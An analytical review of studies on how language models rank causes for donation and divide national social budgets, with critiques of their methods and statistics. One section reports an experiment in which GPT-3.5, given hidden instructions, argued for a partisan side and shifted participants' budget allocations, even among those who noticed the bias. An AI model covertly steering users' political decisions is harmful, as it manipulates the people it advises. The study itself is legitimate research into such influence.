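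Larger changes in wording affect the answers more. One commenter wrote a prompt in which a parent, after taking a son to the hospital, feels privileged and asks how to help. Over a couple of attempts, Gemini's replies contained nothing resembling effective altruism. Another commenter asked ChatGPT about *tzedakah*, the Jewish obligation to give. It suggested giving most of the money to causes such as the local poor and the Jewish safety net, and 10 to 20 percent to the "highest-impact" global giving.

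The author's personal settings might also have influenced the replies. The author had used private chats, but a commenter pointed out that Claude can still read a user's custom instructions in that mode. The author also suspected that being in the San Francisco Bay Area, where effective altruism has many followers, might have had an effect. To check, the commenter sent the question to all the models and a few more through OpenRouter, which reaches them without the user's chatbot account, and found the same tendency. This makes personal settings an unlikely explanation, although the commenter did not report the ranks.

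Another commenter got similar replies from three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen and Kimi, though the pattern was perhaps slightly weaker in the last two. But the questions were in English, and nobody in the discussion reported trying them in Chinese. Someone who asked ChatGPT and Gemini in French and Spanish saw little effect of language but was surprised by how much the replies varied between attempts.

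That variation matters because the table contains one reply per configuration. If every configuration put global health first in only 60 percent of its replies, global health would still come first eight or more times in about one round in six. The OpenRouter check makes it more likely that the tendency is real, but the table doesn't show whether Gemini 3 puts global health first nearly always or a little more than half the time.

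The result for animals looks especially fragile. Only three of the ten replies mentioned animal welfare. When a commenter on a public computer asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Mistral to distribute a million dollars, none allocated any to animals, and neither did DeepSeek when asked later. Another participant objected that users without an account probably get the weakest models.

No real money depended on these replies. One commenter runs a platform on which AI agents donate to people's fundraising campaigns, but four agents had made only 30 donations, worth $186.50 in total, and the operator doesn't claim that such a small sample shows much. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did no better work for outcomes they ranked highly, which is another reason not to assume that an agent will act on its stated priorities.

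### Does having no social position make a model impartial?

The commenter with the hospital prompt also offered an explanation for the original result. People rarely ask where to give money without already having a cause in mind, and effective altruists may have written much of the good text that discusses the question in this general form. The models could then be giving the answer that is most common when the question does come up. The author replied that the question hadn't required an impartial answer, since a model could have favored AI projects or something its developer's owners care about.

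*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) suggests a reason to take such impartial answers more seriously. Nobody can fully step behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, because a rich person who imagines not knowing their wealth still has a rich person's experience. A language model has no class, race or family to forget, and it has learned from text by and about people in many positions. Its judgments might therefore approximate what Neuman calls a "view from everywhere", which is impartial because it combines many identities instead of excluding them. The abstract mentions data comparing people, base models (models before post-training) and finished models, but the draft contains no results, so the idea is still a hypothesis.

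The comparison with Rawls's choosers also has a weakness. They protect the worst-off members of their society because they might turn out to be among them, but a model will not live in that society. It is more like the disinterested observer Adam Smith imagined, who may be impartial without giving the worst-off any special priority.

A bigger problem is the model's dependence on human text. Neuman acknowledges that literate and affluent people write and preserve more of it, that many training collections favor English, and that outsiders often write the descriptions of marginalized groups. A minority view with a coherent literature may also influence a model more than a common intuition that people seldom write down. Effective altruism seems to be an example. If the commenter's explanation is right, the giving test reflects the view of a small group that writes a lot about charity, and a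 model's lack of a social position doesn't correct for that.

Post-training can also influence answers by rewarding talk of fairness and inclusion. So a model that recommends reducing inequality may be applying Rawls's principle, averaging the positions in its training text, repeating the norms of educated English-speaking institutions, or using language that its developers rewarded. Neuman expects these causes to produce similar prose, so the wording of a reply won't show which one produced it.

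Neuman therefore proposes experiments in which researchers give a model the same dilemma with no identity, with an assigned one such as employer or worker, and after telling it that it doesn't know which position it will occupy. Another version would add Harsanyi's assumption that every position is equally likely. Researchers could also describe invented groups, such as the Orins, Belans and Taves, by income, health and exposure to risk, and then attach familiar labels to the same facts. If the model's choice changes, the labels caused the change. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would help show at which stage of training a tendency arose.

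If a model's choices stayed the same when the labels changed, that would be evidence of impartiality but not of any particular principle, since neither efficiency nor maximin depends on labels. To distinguish the two, Neuman would add policies that impose severe losses on a small, badly-off group for a modest gain in the total.

### Few studies have models rank social goals

There is very little direct evidence on how models rank healthcare, education, poverty and inequality. The 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which UN member states adopted in 2015, would be an obvious list to use, because they include all four. *Surveying Attitudinal Alignment between Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature on models' attitudes to these goals but includes no experiment in which models rank them. Its discussion of poverty, for example, contrasts the data that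 models rely on with people's experience and empathy, but does not indicate whether a model would put poverty ahead of education.

*EthosGPT* (2025) includes a question about national priorities from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion study. The question asks for the two most important aims for a country over the next ten years. The options are maintaining order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech, so a model cannot choose healthcare or education.

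The closest match is *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), which asked ChatGPT for the three biggest problems in the world and compared its answers under neutral and political personas. Inequality came second in every version, but the explanations of it differed. One persona's answer stressed inflation and the cost of living, while another's stressed access to healthcare, education and economic opportunities. Because the latter answer treats healthcare and education as parts of inequality, the list can't show which of the three ChatGPT would fund first. Education was a central theme in the answers about how to improve the world, but the neutral answer called for wider access to good schooling, while one persona's answer called for investment in quality without mentioning access.

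A ranking by name alone can therefore hide a disagreement about content. Two models that both put "inequality" second may recommend entirely different policies.

### What people put first

There are much larger surveys of people. In MY World, the United Nations asked participants to pick the six of 16 issues that mattered most to them and their families. The UN's *We the Peoples* (2014) reports results from about seven million votes in 194 countries. Education came first, followed by healthcare, jobs, honest and responsive government, affordable food, protection against crime, clean water, support for people who can't work, and equality between men and women. Climate change came last. The list had no option for poverty or income inequality as such.

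ODI, a London think tank, noted in its summary of the results that more than half of participants chose each of the top four issues. If people had picked at random, each issue would have appeared on 37.5 percent of ballots. The top issues were therefore clearly popular, but their order is harder to interpret because nobody had to choose between them. If all of 100 voters pick education, and 90 of them also pick healthcare and care more about it, education still finishes first.

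The sample was also far from representative. Over 70 percent of the voters were younger than 30, as UN News reported in *‘7 million voices’ weigh in on future development agenda in UN survey* (2014), and only 4 percent came from countries with very high human development, a UN measure of income, schooling and life expectancy. Rankings also varied by voting method, with phone and internet access coming eighth among people who voted by mobile phone and fifteenth among those who voted on paper.

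The United Nations presents education, health and jobs as priorities "whoever you are or wherever you live", but its own breakdown shows that priorities varied between groups. Healthcare came first among voters over 61 with only primary schooling. It ranked much lower in countries with very high human development, probably because people there already have good care. Voters in Oceania put action on climate change seventh, ahead of both healthcare and jobs. A later UN survey found a similar divide. Respondents in more developed countries tended to give the highest priority to the environment and human rights, while those in less developed countries tended to give it to reducing conflict and meeting basic needs such as jobs, healthcare and education (UN News, 2021).

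The ranking also changes when poverty is one of the options. In April and May 2021, the polling company Ipsos asked 20,000 adults in 28 countries about the Sustainable Development Goals. IISD's *Public Opinion Survey Ranks Global Priorities for SDGs* reports that ending hunger came first, ending poverty second and good health third. Education was in the next group, with clean water and decent work. Reducing inequality was among the top priorities only in Belgium. Some of the difference from MY World may come from the countries and ages surveyed, or from the pandemic, but MY World did not list poverty as an option, so a voter who wanted to fight it in 2014 had to choose jobs, food or schooling instead.

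### Why a charity question and a national question can disagree

The giving test and these surveys differ in who can benefit, so comparing them doesn't establish that models rank health slightly higher than people do. A donor may help anyone in the world, while a national government is mainly responsible for its own residents. Suppose $10,000 brings 100 units of benefit when spent on malaria nets abroad, five when spent on reading lessons at home and two when spent on longer clinic hours at home. A model that favors the most benefit per dollar will choose health if it can give anywhere and education if it must spend the money at home, even though its principle and its facts are the same in both cases.

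A donor also decides only about the next few dollars, like the council with its next million, and may choose a malaria charity because the state already pays for schools. A government deciding on its whole budget can't assume that schools are already paid for, because it is the one that funds them. Some goals are also hard to advance with a donation. Governments can reduce income inequality through taxes, wage laws and benefits, but a person with a few hundred dollars to give away can't do anything comparable. So inequality may be missing from a model's list of charities even if the same model would put it first for a government.

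MY World asked a third kind of question, about the voters' own lives and families. A young person looking for work has good reason to choose jobs without believing that jobs should come first for society. Researchers could give a model the same 16 issues, but a model has no life or family of its own to improve, so they would have to ask about another person's life and family.

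## Dividing a public budget between sectors

For *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked four models in April 2026 to divide the social budgets of Spain ($390 billion) and Germany ($1.2 trillion) among 72 sub-categories in twelve areas. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok-4, and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The instructions cast the model as a public policy expert, described the country's main problems, and required percentages that add up to exactly 100, with a dollar amount and a short justification for every sub-category. Each model produced six budgets per country at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 48.

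The researchers compared the results with approximate shares of actual spending from OECD and Eurostat statistics. On average, the models gave pensions about a third of their actual share and housing more than four times its actual share. The table shows the four models' average allocations as percentages of the budget. Where the paper gives separate averages for the two countries, Spain comes first. The last column shows what each area would get if a model gave all 72 sub-categories the same amount.

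| Area | Sub-categories | Average of the models | Actual spending (approximate) | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 11 | 18.6 | 25–30 | 15.3 |
| Pensions and older people | 5 | 15.3 / 14.1 | 40–45 | 6.9 |
| Employment | 7 | 11.2 | 5–6 | 9.7 |
| Housing and homelessness | 7 | 8.7 / 8.2 | 1–3 | 9.7 |
| Children and family | 6 | 5.9 | 8–10 | 8.3 |
| Migration and integration | 5 | 2.1 / 3.5 | no figure | 6.9 |

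The averages hide large differences between the models. In Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6 percent, DeepSeek 16.4, GPT-4o 7.9 and Grok about 11.3 (inferred from the average). In Germany the shares ranged from 8.0 percent (GPT-4o) to 19.7 (Claude).

The low share for pensions is weak evidence that the models consider pensions unimportant. By the paper's figures, Spain spends about 12.6 percent of its national income on pensions, which would be roughly $189 billion of the $390 billion budget. The average model budget contains about $60 billion for pensions and older people, and GPT-4o's contains $31 billion. Taken literally, these are cuts of two thirds or more, but the researchers didn't ask the models whether Spain should make such cuts. A model that filled in 72 percentages may not have worked out what they would mean for a pensioner.

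### The reference leaves out education

The comparison with actual spending has a flaw that makes some of these gaps look larger than they are. Education was one of the twelve areas the models had to fund, but the OECD's figures on social expenditure do not cover schools and universities, and the paper's reference has no line for education. The reference also has no lines for gender equality, social inclusion, community life, justice, the environment or migration. It does have one for disability (6 to 8 percent), which was not on the models' list. A model that funded everything on its list would therefore have given pensions and health smaller shares than the reference does, even if it had kept the two in their actual proportion to each other.

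The five areas that appear on both sides allow a fairer comparison. They received about 60 percent of the models' money, and they make up about 86 percent of the reference if each range counts at its midpoint. As shares of these five areas alone, the figures look like this:

| Area | Models | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 26% | 49% |
| Health | 31% | 32% |
| Employment | 19% | 6% |
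| Housing | 15% | 2% |
| Children and family | 10% | 10% |

The shortfalls in health and family spending that Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán report disappear almost entirely. Pensions still get only about half their actual share, and the excess for housing and employment grows. The reference is also rough, because it gives the same ranges for both countries. By the paper's own figures, pensions take up about 48 percent of Spain's social budget, above the 40 to 45 percent in the table.

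### People spread money over whatever is on the list

Even the remaining gaps might reflect the number of sub-categories in each sector more than the models' priorities. A model with no priorities, which gave every sub-category the same amount, would spend the most on health, which had eleven sub-categories, and more on housing, which had seven, than on pensions, which had five.

People similarly divide the same resource differently depending on how the options are grouped, a tendency psychologists call partition dependence. In one example from *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005), participants divided hypothetical donations among one international fund and four local ones. The international fund received 21 percent on average when all five funds appeared as separate options, and 55 percent when the four local funds appeared under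 a single heading. An even split would give it 20 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second.

In another of their experiments, students advised their university on how to divide financial aid among families in six income brackets. One group saw five brackets below $75,000 and one above, while the other saw one below and five above. The instructions called the brackets arbitrary, yet the first group gave 95.9 percent of the money to families below $75,000 and the second gave them 47.7 percent. An even split across brackets would have given those families 83 and 17 percent. Both groups favored poorer families, but the share they gave them differed by 48 percentage points depending on how the brackets were drawn.

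Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated this at Wesleyan University, where students had recently protested over financial aid and were likely to have firm views about it. The 121 participants gave 94.7 percent with the first list and 49.4 percent with the second. The researchers then showed 98 other people both lists side by side and had each person fill in one, chosen by the last digit of their student number. The result barely changed (93.0 and 51.7 percent), so the effect persisted even when people knew the brackets were arbitrary.

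Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, attribute such results to a bias towards dividing resources evenly among the listed options. The final division is a compromise between this bias and people's preferences. Another explanation is that people treat the list as information. Someone who sees seven lines for housing may reasonably infer that whoever wrote the list thinks housing matters.

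In one of the original experiments, which was about choosing wine, the effect was weaker among people with more expertise. Xing and colleagues also mention three failed attempts to reproduce an experiment with bowls of candy. A reviewer of *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (PCI Registered Reports, 2022), a plan to repeat three of the original experiments, doubted the charity result in a published review. Participants first divided 100 percent between international and local funds and then another 100 percent among the local ones, and the reviewer suspected that many would not understand the second figure as a share of the first. The financial aid result doesn't have this problem, and it is the one that most resembles a budget.

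People also lean towards even splits when dividing public spending. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, asked Israelis how they would ideally divide a national or municipal budget. With four categories, the most common answer was 25 percent for each (128 responses), followed by 40 percent for one and 20 for each of the others (96). With three categories, the most common answer was 40, 30 and 30, which is as close to an even split as multiples of ten allow.

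### Do the models mirror public debate?

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán argue instead that pensions and health dominate the actual budget because of commitments made over decades, while housing and youth unemployment dominate public discussion. In their view, the models learned from text and so are "mirrors of public debate rather than of fiscal reality".

The housing figures don't support the idea that public debate pushed up the models' housing allocations. If it had, housing should have received more than an even share of the budget. Seven of the 72 sub-categories concerned housing, so an even share would have been 9.7 percent. The models gave it 8.7 percent in Spain and 8.2 percent in Germany, which is far more than governments spend but less than an even share.

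Employment fits the explanation better, since its 11.2 percent share is above both the even split and actual spending. But the prompt for Spain stated that youth unemployment was about 28 percent, so a model could have raised employment's share in response to that figure. The prompts also mentioned housing problems in both countries. The researchers would have had to run the same task without these descriptions to find out whether the models favor these sectors unprompted.

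Migration is a problem for the explanation. It has been one of the most heated subjects in German politics for a decade, and the German prompt mentioned the integration of more than two million refugees, but the models gave it 3.5 percent, half of what an even split would have given it. The paper explains this separately, as under-representation of sensitive subjects in the training data. With one explanation for the subjects that get more money and another for those that get less, almost any result would fit. A real test would check whether a measure of public attention, such as Eurobarometer's regular question about the two most important issues facing the respondent's country, predicts the shares.

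An even split can't be the whole explanation either. Pensions and migration had five sub-categories each, but in Spain pensions received seven times as much as migration. The models clearly gave some areas more weight than others, and the averages look like the compromise that researchers found in people. Mixing three parts even split with one part actual spending would give pensions 15.8 percent, health 18.3 and housing 7.8, all within a percentage point of the Spanish averages or, for health, the reported overall average. The mixture would miss employment and family by more than two points each, and since the proportions were chosen to fit, the match is only suggestive. GPT-4o comes closest to an even split on pensions, giving them 7.9 and 8.0 percent where an even split would give 6.9, while Claude gives them 25.6 percent.

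The number of sub-categories also limits what a model can express. A model that gives every line at least 1 percent has only 28 points left to allocate, and even if it put them all into pensions, pensions would get only 33 percent. Models also seem to use round numbers often. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), which examined investment advice, 89 to 100 percent of the percentages that models recommended without searching the web were multiples of 5, with GPT-4o at 100. Most lines of a 72-line budget can't be multiples of 5, but models may still have favored round numbers on a smaller scale. Grok gave social inclusion in Germany exactly 5 percent in all six runs.

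The simplest way to separate these explanations is to change the list, giving pensions eleven lines and health five while keeping the areas the same. A model with firm priorities would produce nearly the same totals, while one that spreads money over the lines would move a large part of the health budget to pensions. All 48 budgets used the same list, so they cannot distinguish between the two. None of the experiments on partition dependence described above involved a language model, so the role of partition dependence here remains a hypothesis, though it explains the housing figures better than public debate does.

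The paper also attributes the pattern to training data rather than to post-training, when companies shaped the models' answers. Its design cannot support that claim, because all four models had gone through post-training. Comparing them with versions that had not would help test it.

### How solid are the differences between models?

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán report that the models differ significantly in all eleven areas they tested for Spain and in nine of eleven for Germany. Some of their test results are impossible with the sample size they give, which is six runs for each of four models. The Mann–Whitney test compares two models by pairing every run of one with every run of the other, and its statistic, U, counts the pairs in which the first model's value is higher. Six runs each make 36 pairs, so U cannot exceed 36. For pensions in Spain, they report a U of 555 for Claude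 against GPT-4o and 628 for Claude against DeepSeek. The Kruskal–Wallis test compares all four models at once, and its statistic, H, cannot exceed 23 with 24 runs. Six of the 22 reported H values are higher, including 49.5 for justice in Spain.

The researchers probably counted each sub-category as a separate observation. Five pension lines in six runs make 30 values per model and 900 pairs, and a U of 628 out of 900 gives a p-value of about 0.008, which matches the paper. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models did not really differ.) However, the 30 values are not independent, because each run produced five of them together, and the lines differ for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a basic state pension costing more than a day center in any budget.

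For pensions in Spain, the mistake makes the gap between Claude and two other models look less certain than it is. Claude's Spanish runs put 24 to 26 percent into pensions, DeepSeek's put in 12 to 20 percent, and GPT-4o's put in even less. Every Claude run is above every run of the other two, so U is 36 out of 36 in both comparisons. If two models were alike, chance would separate six runs from six this completely in 2 of 924 cases, or 0.2 percent. The Bonferroni correction for comparing six pairs of models multiplies this p-value by six, which raises it to 1.3 percent. The paper's p-values, 0.017 and 0.008, appear to be uncorrected, and the same correction would raise them to about 10 and 5 percent. For the other areas, the tests would have to be repeated on the totals of each run.

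The paper reports no test for the twelfth area, gender equality, even though one of its five hypotheses was that the Chinese model, DeepSeek, would give less to gender equality than the three American models. DeepSeek did give less, but it also gave the least in most other areas, which is odd if every budget adds up to 100.

In the Spanish figures, Claude spent 48 percent on pensions and health, which leaves 52 percent for the other ten areas. DeepSeek spent 16.4 percent on pensions and no more than Claude's 22.4 percent on health, so it should have had at least 61 percent for the other ten. Yet it came last in most of them, which is very unlikely if it had more to spend there than Claude. DeepSeek's percentages probably added up to less than 100, and the paper doesn't report checking the totals. If they did fall short, its low figure for gender equality may reflect an incomplete budget.

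GPT-4o's budgets also seem to have gaps. The paper gives the model's average pension line as 1.8 percent, and five such lines would total 9.0 percent instead of 7.9. About three missing pension lines out of thirty would explain both this difference and the U of 555. One possible cause is the limit of 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply. This left about 55 tokens for each sub-category's name, percentage, amount and justification, so longer replies may have been cut off or merged some lines.

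Claude's and DeepSeek's Spanish budgets have a correlation of 0.99 (0.97 for Germany), against 0.80 for Claude and GPT-4o. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that a model's country of origin doesn't predict its priorities, and that models divide instead into those that concentrate the money and those that spread it. The first conclusion is reasonable, as far as four models can support it. But such a high correlation doesn't mean that the two models agree about priorities in general. The study uses Pearson's correlation, which isn't affected by overall size, so a budget that adds up to 70 can correlate perfectly with one that adds up to 100. It also depends heavily on the largest items. Suppose one model gives a single line 20 percent and another gives it 12 percent, while their other 71 lines vary by about 0.3 points with no relation between the models. The correlation is still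 about 0.96. The figure of 0.99 therefore shows mainly that Claude and DeepSeek put their largest sums on the same lines. A rank correlation over the twelve areas would better measure shared priorities.

Repeated runs of the same model also differed, some much more than others. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7 to 24 percent, so a single run could have put health near the top or well down the list. A model's consistency can evidently vary by country too. Claude's share for pensions had a standard deviation of only 0.76 points in Spain but ranged from 15 to 26 percent in Germany. Grok's German runs all stayed close to 14.8 percent.

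Claude was also the only model whose order of priorities clearly changed with the country. It gave pensions a larger share of the budget than health in Spain (25.6 percent against 22.4), but a smaller one in Germany (19.7 percent against 25.7). The researchers consider this a coherent response to the prompts, since the Spanish one mentioned underfunded long-term care. That may be right, but both prompts mentioned an ageing population, and ageing is no reason to spend a smaller share on pensions in Germany. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each gave the two countries nearly the same budget.

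The written justifications add little. The prompt asked for an amount for each of 72 lines, or 432 lines over six runs, so the format roughly accounts for GPT-4o using the word "billion" about 400 times per country. The researchers instead interpret the count as a habit of reasoning in sums of money, in contrast to Claude and DeepSeek, which wrote more about programs and support.

### What citizens say they want

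Actual spending is not a moral judgement, so a better comparison would be with what people want. Most surveys, however, do not ask people for a complete budget. In the International Social Survey Programme's questionnaire on the role of government, respondents say whether the government should spend more or less on each of several areas, such as health, education and pensions, and are reminded that much more spending might require higher taxes. They can ask for more of everything, so their answers show which areas are popular but not which should come first. The answers also concern changes to the present budget, like the choice about a city's next million, rather than its overall division.

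*Zwischen Wählerwille und Haushaltspolitik* (Lohse, Börger and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 policy areas using a representative German survey. Respondents saw a few areas at a time and picked the most and least important, a method called best–worst scaling. Health and long-term care had broad support, with little difference between the parties' voters. Energy supply, infrastructure and transport ranked in the middle. Defense and climate policy were not among the top priorities of many voter groups, despite their prominence in politics. In European polls that required people to name a single area of the welfare state, education and health came well ahead of pensions.

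The models' budgets agree with this in one respect, since on average they gave more to health than to pensions, whereas governments spend more on pensions. The models' ordering may therefore look like an error when compared with the official accounts, but it is not unusual as a preference. The agreement is weak evidence of shared priorities, because an even split would also put health first. There is no comparable human figure for housing or employment, the two areas where the models' allocations most exceeded actual spending.

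A survey in Austria shows how models and people could be properly compared. VieCER, the Vienna Center for Electoral Research, asked people aged 14 and over to imagine government spending as 100 points divided among ten listed areas. They first estimated how many points each area receives and then said how many it should receive. The estimate matters because someone who wants 20 points for pensions may be asking for a cut or an increase, depending on what they think pensions get now. Researchers could ask a model both questions. If GPT-4o estimated that pensions take 45 percent of Spain's social budget and still gave them 8 percent, that would be a remarkable preference. If it estimated 10 percent, the low share would reflect a factual error. The choice of areas would still affect the answers, but the model and the survey respondents would be given the same list.

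Comparing two complete budgets also requires a decision about which differences matter. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán planned to use the mean absolute deviation, which averages the gaps between a model's shares and the reference and ignores their direction. Amster and colleagues give an example of how much depends on such choices. Suppose a voter's ideal is 50, 30 and 20 percent for three areas, and the alternatives are:

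| Alternative | Sum of the gaps | Sum of the squared gaps | Smallest share of the ideal amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 30, 29 | **18** | 162 | 82% |
| 43, 40, 17 | 20 | **158** | 85% |
| 43, 26, 31 | 22 | 186 | **86%** |

A different budget (in bold) scores best on each measure. The first is the closest overall, the second avoids large gaps, and the third protects the area that suffers the largest proportional cut. When Amster and colleagues had people choose between pairs of such budgets, none of the usual measures described most people's choices. Fewer than one in ten participants consistently treated equal-sized cuts and increases alike and all areas alike. So citizens may much prefer one model's budget to another's even if both are equally far from what they want by one of these measures.

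### When a model advises on a budget

A model's way of dividing money matters more if people adopt it. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, with 299 Americans (150 Republicans and 149 Democrats). Each participant played a mayor dividing a city's remaining funds among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Because they divided only leftover money, the task was closer to choosing how to spend the next million than the Spanish and German budgets were. Participants made a first allocation, sent it to a chatbot for comments, discussed it in at least three messages and made a final allocation.

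The chatbot was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that predates GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it argue as a liberal with one group and as a conservative with another, and a third group talked to a neutral version. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose chatbot argued for the political side opposite their own, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

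| Sector | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

All eight changes were in the direction of the chatbot's bias, although the last one could be due to chance. These are changes from the first allocation to the second, and some might have happened with any chatbot, so Fisher and colleagues also compared each biased group with the neutral one. Of the 16 comparisons (two parties, two biases and four sectors), 12 were significant at the 5 percent level, but the one for the extra money that Democrats gave to public safety was not.

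About half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the allocation. The biased versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different goals, such as citizens' safety or a more equitable society. Of those who talked to a biased chatbot, 54 percent recognized the bias, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that this protected them from its influence. People who said they knew more about AI than most may have been influenced slightly less, but the evidence is weak, and the researchers did not assign knowledge at random.

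The experiment measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so the shifts may have faded within days. The participants were American partisans recruited online, no real city's money was involved, and the researchers used a single model with one set of instructions. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite the study as a reason to expect the models' low shares for pensions to carry over into real decisions, which goes beyond what it tested. Fisher and colleagues instructed their chatbots to take a side and had them comment on a budget the participant had already drafted, while GPT-4o produced its Spanish budget with no participant to persuade. A Spanish official who asked it for a first draft might move towards its 7.9 percent for pensions, or might notice that more than four fifths of the pension money was missing and reject the draft.

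## Forced choices between policies and between principles

A model can give something to every line when it divides a budget, but not when it must choose between two policies. Zhou and Ackerman asked seven models to make such choices, presenting each pair of policies in both orders. The 136 proposals covered subjects such as the environment, education, taxes and public safety, and many came from American political debate. The researchers fitted a separate Thurstonian ranking to each model's choices. The table shows the three highest-ranked proposals and the lowest.

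| Model | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Green New Deal | Sentencing reform | Task force on systemic racism | Abortion ban |
| Kimi K2.5 | Green New Deal | Sentencing reform | Child Tax Credit | Abortion ban |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Equality Act | Child Tax Credit | Closing coal plants | Abortion ban |
| GLM-5.1 | Sentencing reform | Child Tax Credit | Education funding | Abortion ban |
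| MiMo V2.5 Pro | AI safety rules | Sentencing reform | Cap on carbon emissions | Abortion ban |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Child Tax Credit | Closing coal plants | Agricultural research | Border wall and mass deportation |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | Education funding | Child Tax Credit | Agricultural research | Wider death penalty |

The Child Tax Credit is an American tax benefit for families with children. The proposal would expand it and pay it in full even to families who owe little or no income tax, to reduce child poverty. Five of the seven models rank this proposal in their top three. Two models rank a 25 percent increase in public education funding in their top three, and one of them, Qwen3.6 Plus, puts it first. Qwen3.6 Plus has the two proposals almost tied, with scores of 1.77 for education and 1.75 for the tax credit, while its lowest-ranked proposal scores −2.12. No healthcare proposal is in any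 model's top three, though one could still be fourth.

These rankings only loosely measure how models would allocate scarce resources. The Green New Deal would spend $2 trillion on renewable energy over ten years, and the agricultural research would cost $20 billion, so a model that ranks the first higher isn't choosing how to spend a fixed sum. To compare child poverty with education, researchers would have to offer the same $20 billion for either. The wording may also affect the rankings. The education proposal mentions smaller classes and higher teacher salaries but not what the government would cut to pay for them, while most of the lowest-ranked proposals impose bans or punishments. A model that simply favored programs with stated benefits over coercive ones would produce much the same table, and so would one that favored the American Democratic Party's positions.

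### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman mainly asked whether a model's preferences motivate it. In the competitions described earlier, the models wrote essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals or reports on technical failures. Each prompt included a promise to fund an outcome from the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking if its entry won. Some outcomes were policies, and others were saving the lives of animals or of people from various countries and religions. Three other models then judged which entry was better, without seeing the promise.

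In more than half of the 8,400 comparisons, the judges had no majority for either entry. In the rest, the majority favored the preferred outcome 51 percent of the time. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome.

A result like this could also mean that the judges can't detect better work or that the models can't produce it. To check, Zhou and Ackerman promised funding for a children's hospital in both prompts and added a plea for maximum effort to one of them. The version with the plea won 76.8 percent of the time, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped (61.2 percent). So the models could improve their work, and the judges could detect the improvement. A larger gap between the two outcomes in the ranking made no reliable difference, and neither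 did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

A model's ranking can be a consistent set of judgments even if it doesn't affect the model's effort. A film critic may rank two films the same way every time without caring which one sells more tickets. When an official asks a model which of two programs should come first, the model's judgment matters because it can influence the decision, whether or not the model would work harder for the program it ranks first. The gap between ranking and effort matters more to the concern that models have political goals of their own and will act on them, because a ranking by itself is weak evidence of such goals.

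The best reply to Zhou and Ackerman is that writing quality is the wrong measure of a preference's effect. A model could have strong preferences and still write equally well for everyone, because post-training teaches models to serve whoever is asking and the essay prompt told them to focus solely on the topic. If preferences affect behavior, they are more likely to do so when a model decides what to recommend or whether to help. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama et al., 2026), which Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advice on donations is a distributive decision, so the ranking may predict how models behave in distributive cases.

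Zhou and Ackerman also found that models take into account what the sponsor will fund. When the promised outcome was harmful, the entries won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with entries written for no outcome. The researchers chose the harmful outcomes because post-training had probably taught the models to avoid them, not because of their place in a ranking. The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that ranking an outcome highly doesn't make a model write better. It also left out the most advanced models because of their cost.

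### Justice against other medical principles

Like the choice of clinics over schools, a preference for the Child Tax Credit doesn't reveal the principle behind it. Researchers can try to infer the principle by writing options that each represent a different one. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) did this with 208 short medical cases and the four standard principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting patients' decisions), beneficence (improving their health), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (allocating scarce resources fairly). Only justice is directly about distribution, so a choice between justice and autonomy shows the weight a model gives to fair allocation relative to patients' decisions, but not which allocation it treats as fair.

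Eleven models read each case once and replied with a single letter. Justice had the highest win rate in every model, from 57 percent in Qwen3-14B to 70 percent in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were near 69 percent. The models differed more on non-maleficence, which won between 31 and 58 percent of its cases.

In the one case that Zhao and colleagues print in full, a 35-year-old woman asks for an experimental gene therapy. She has a genetic disease that stiffens her legs and causes frequent falls, and supportive care would not slow it. Early reports suggest a small but real chance that she will walk better, but nearly as many patients have suffered permanent damage. Her neurologist and the ethics committee agree that she understands the risks but fear that the therapy will harm her. The model must either go ahead with the therapy, which counts as a win for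 autonomy, or recommend against it, which counts as a win for non-maleficence.

No other patient loses anything in this case, so it isn't a distributive dilemma. The label can also leave out the reason for a choice. A model might choose the therapy on the grounds that the woman has a right to decide, or that the chance of walking better is worth the risk. The second reason is closer to beneficence, but the answer counts for autonomy either way.

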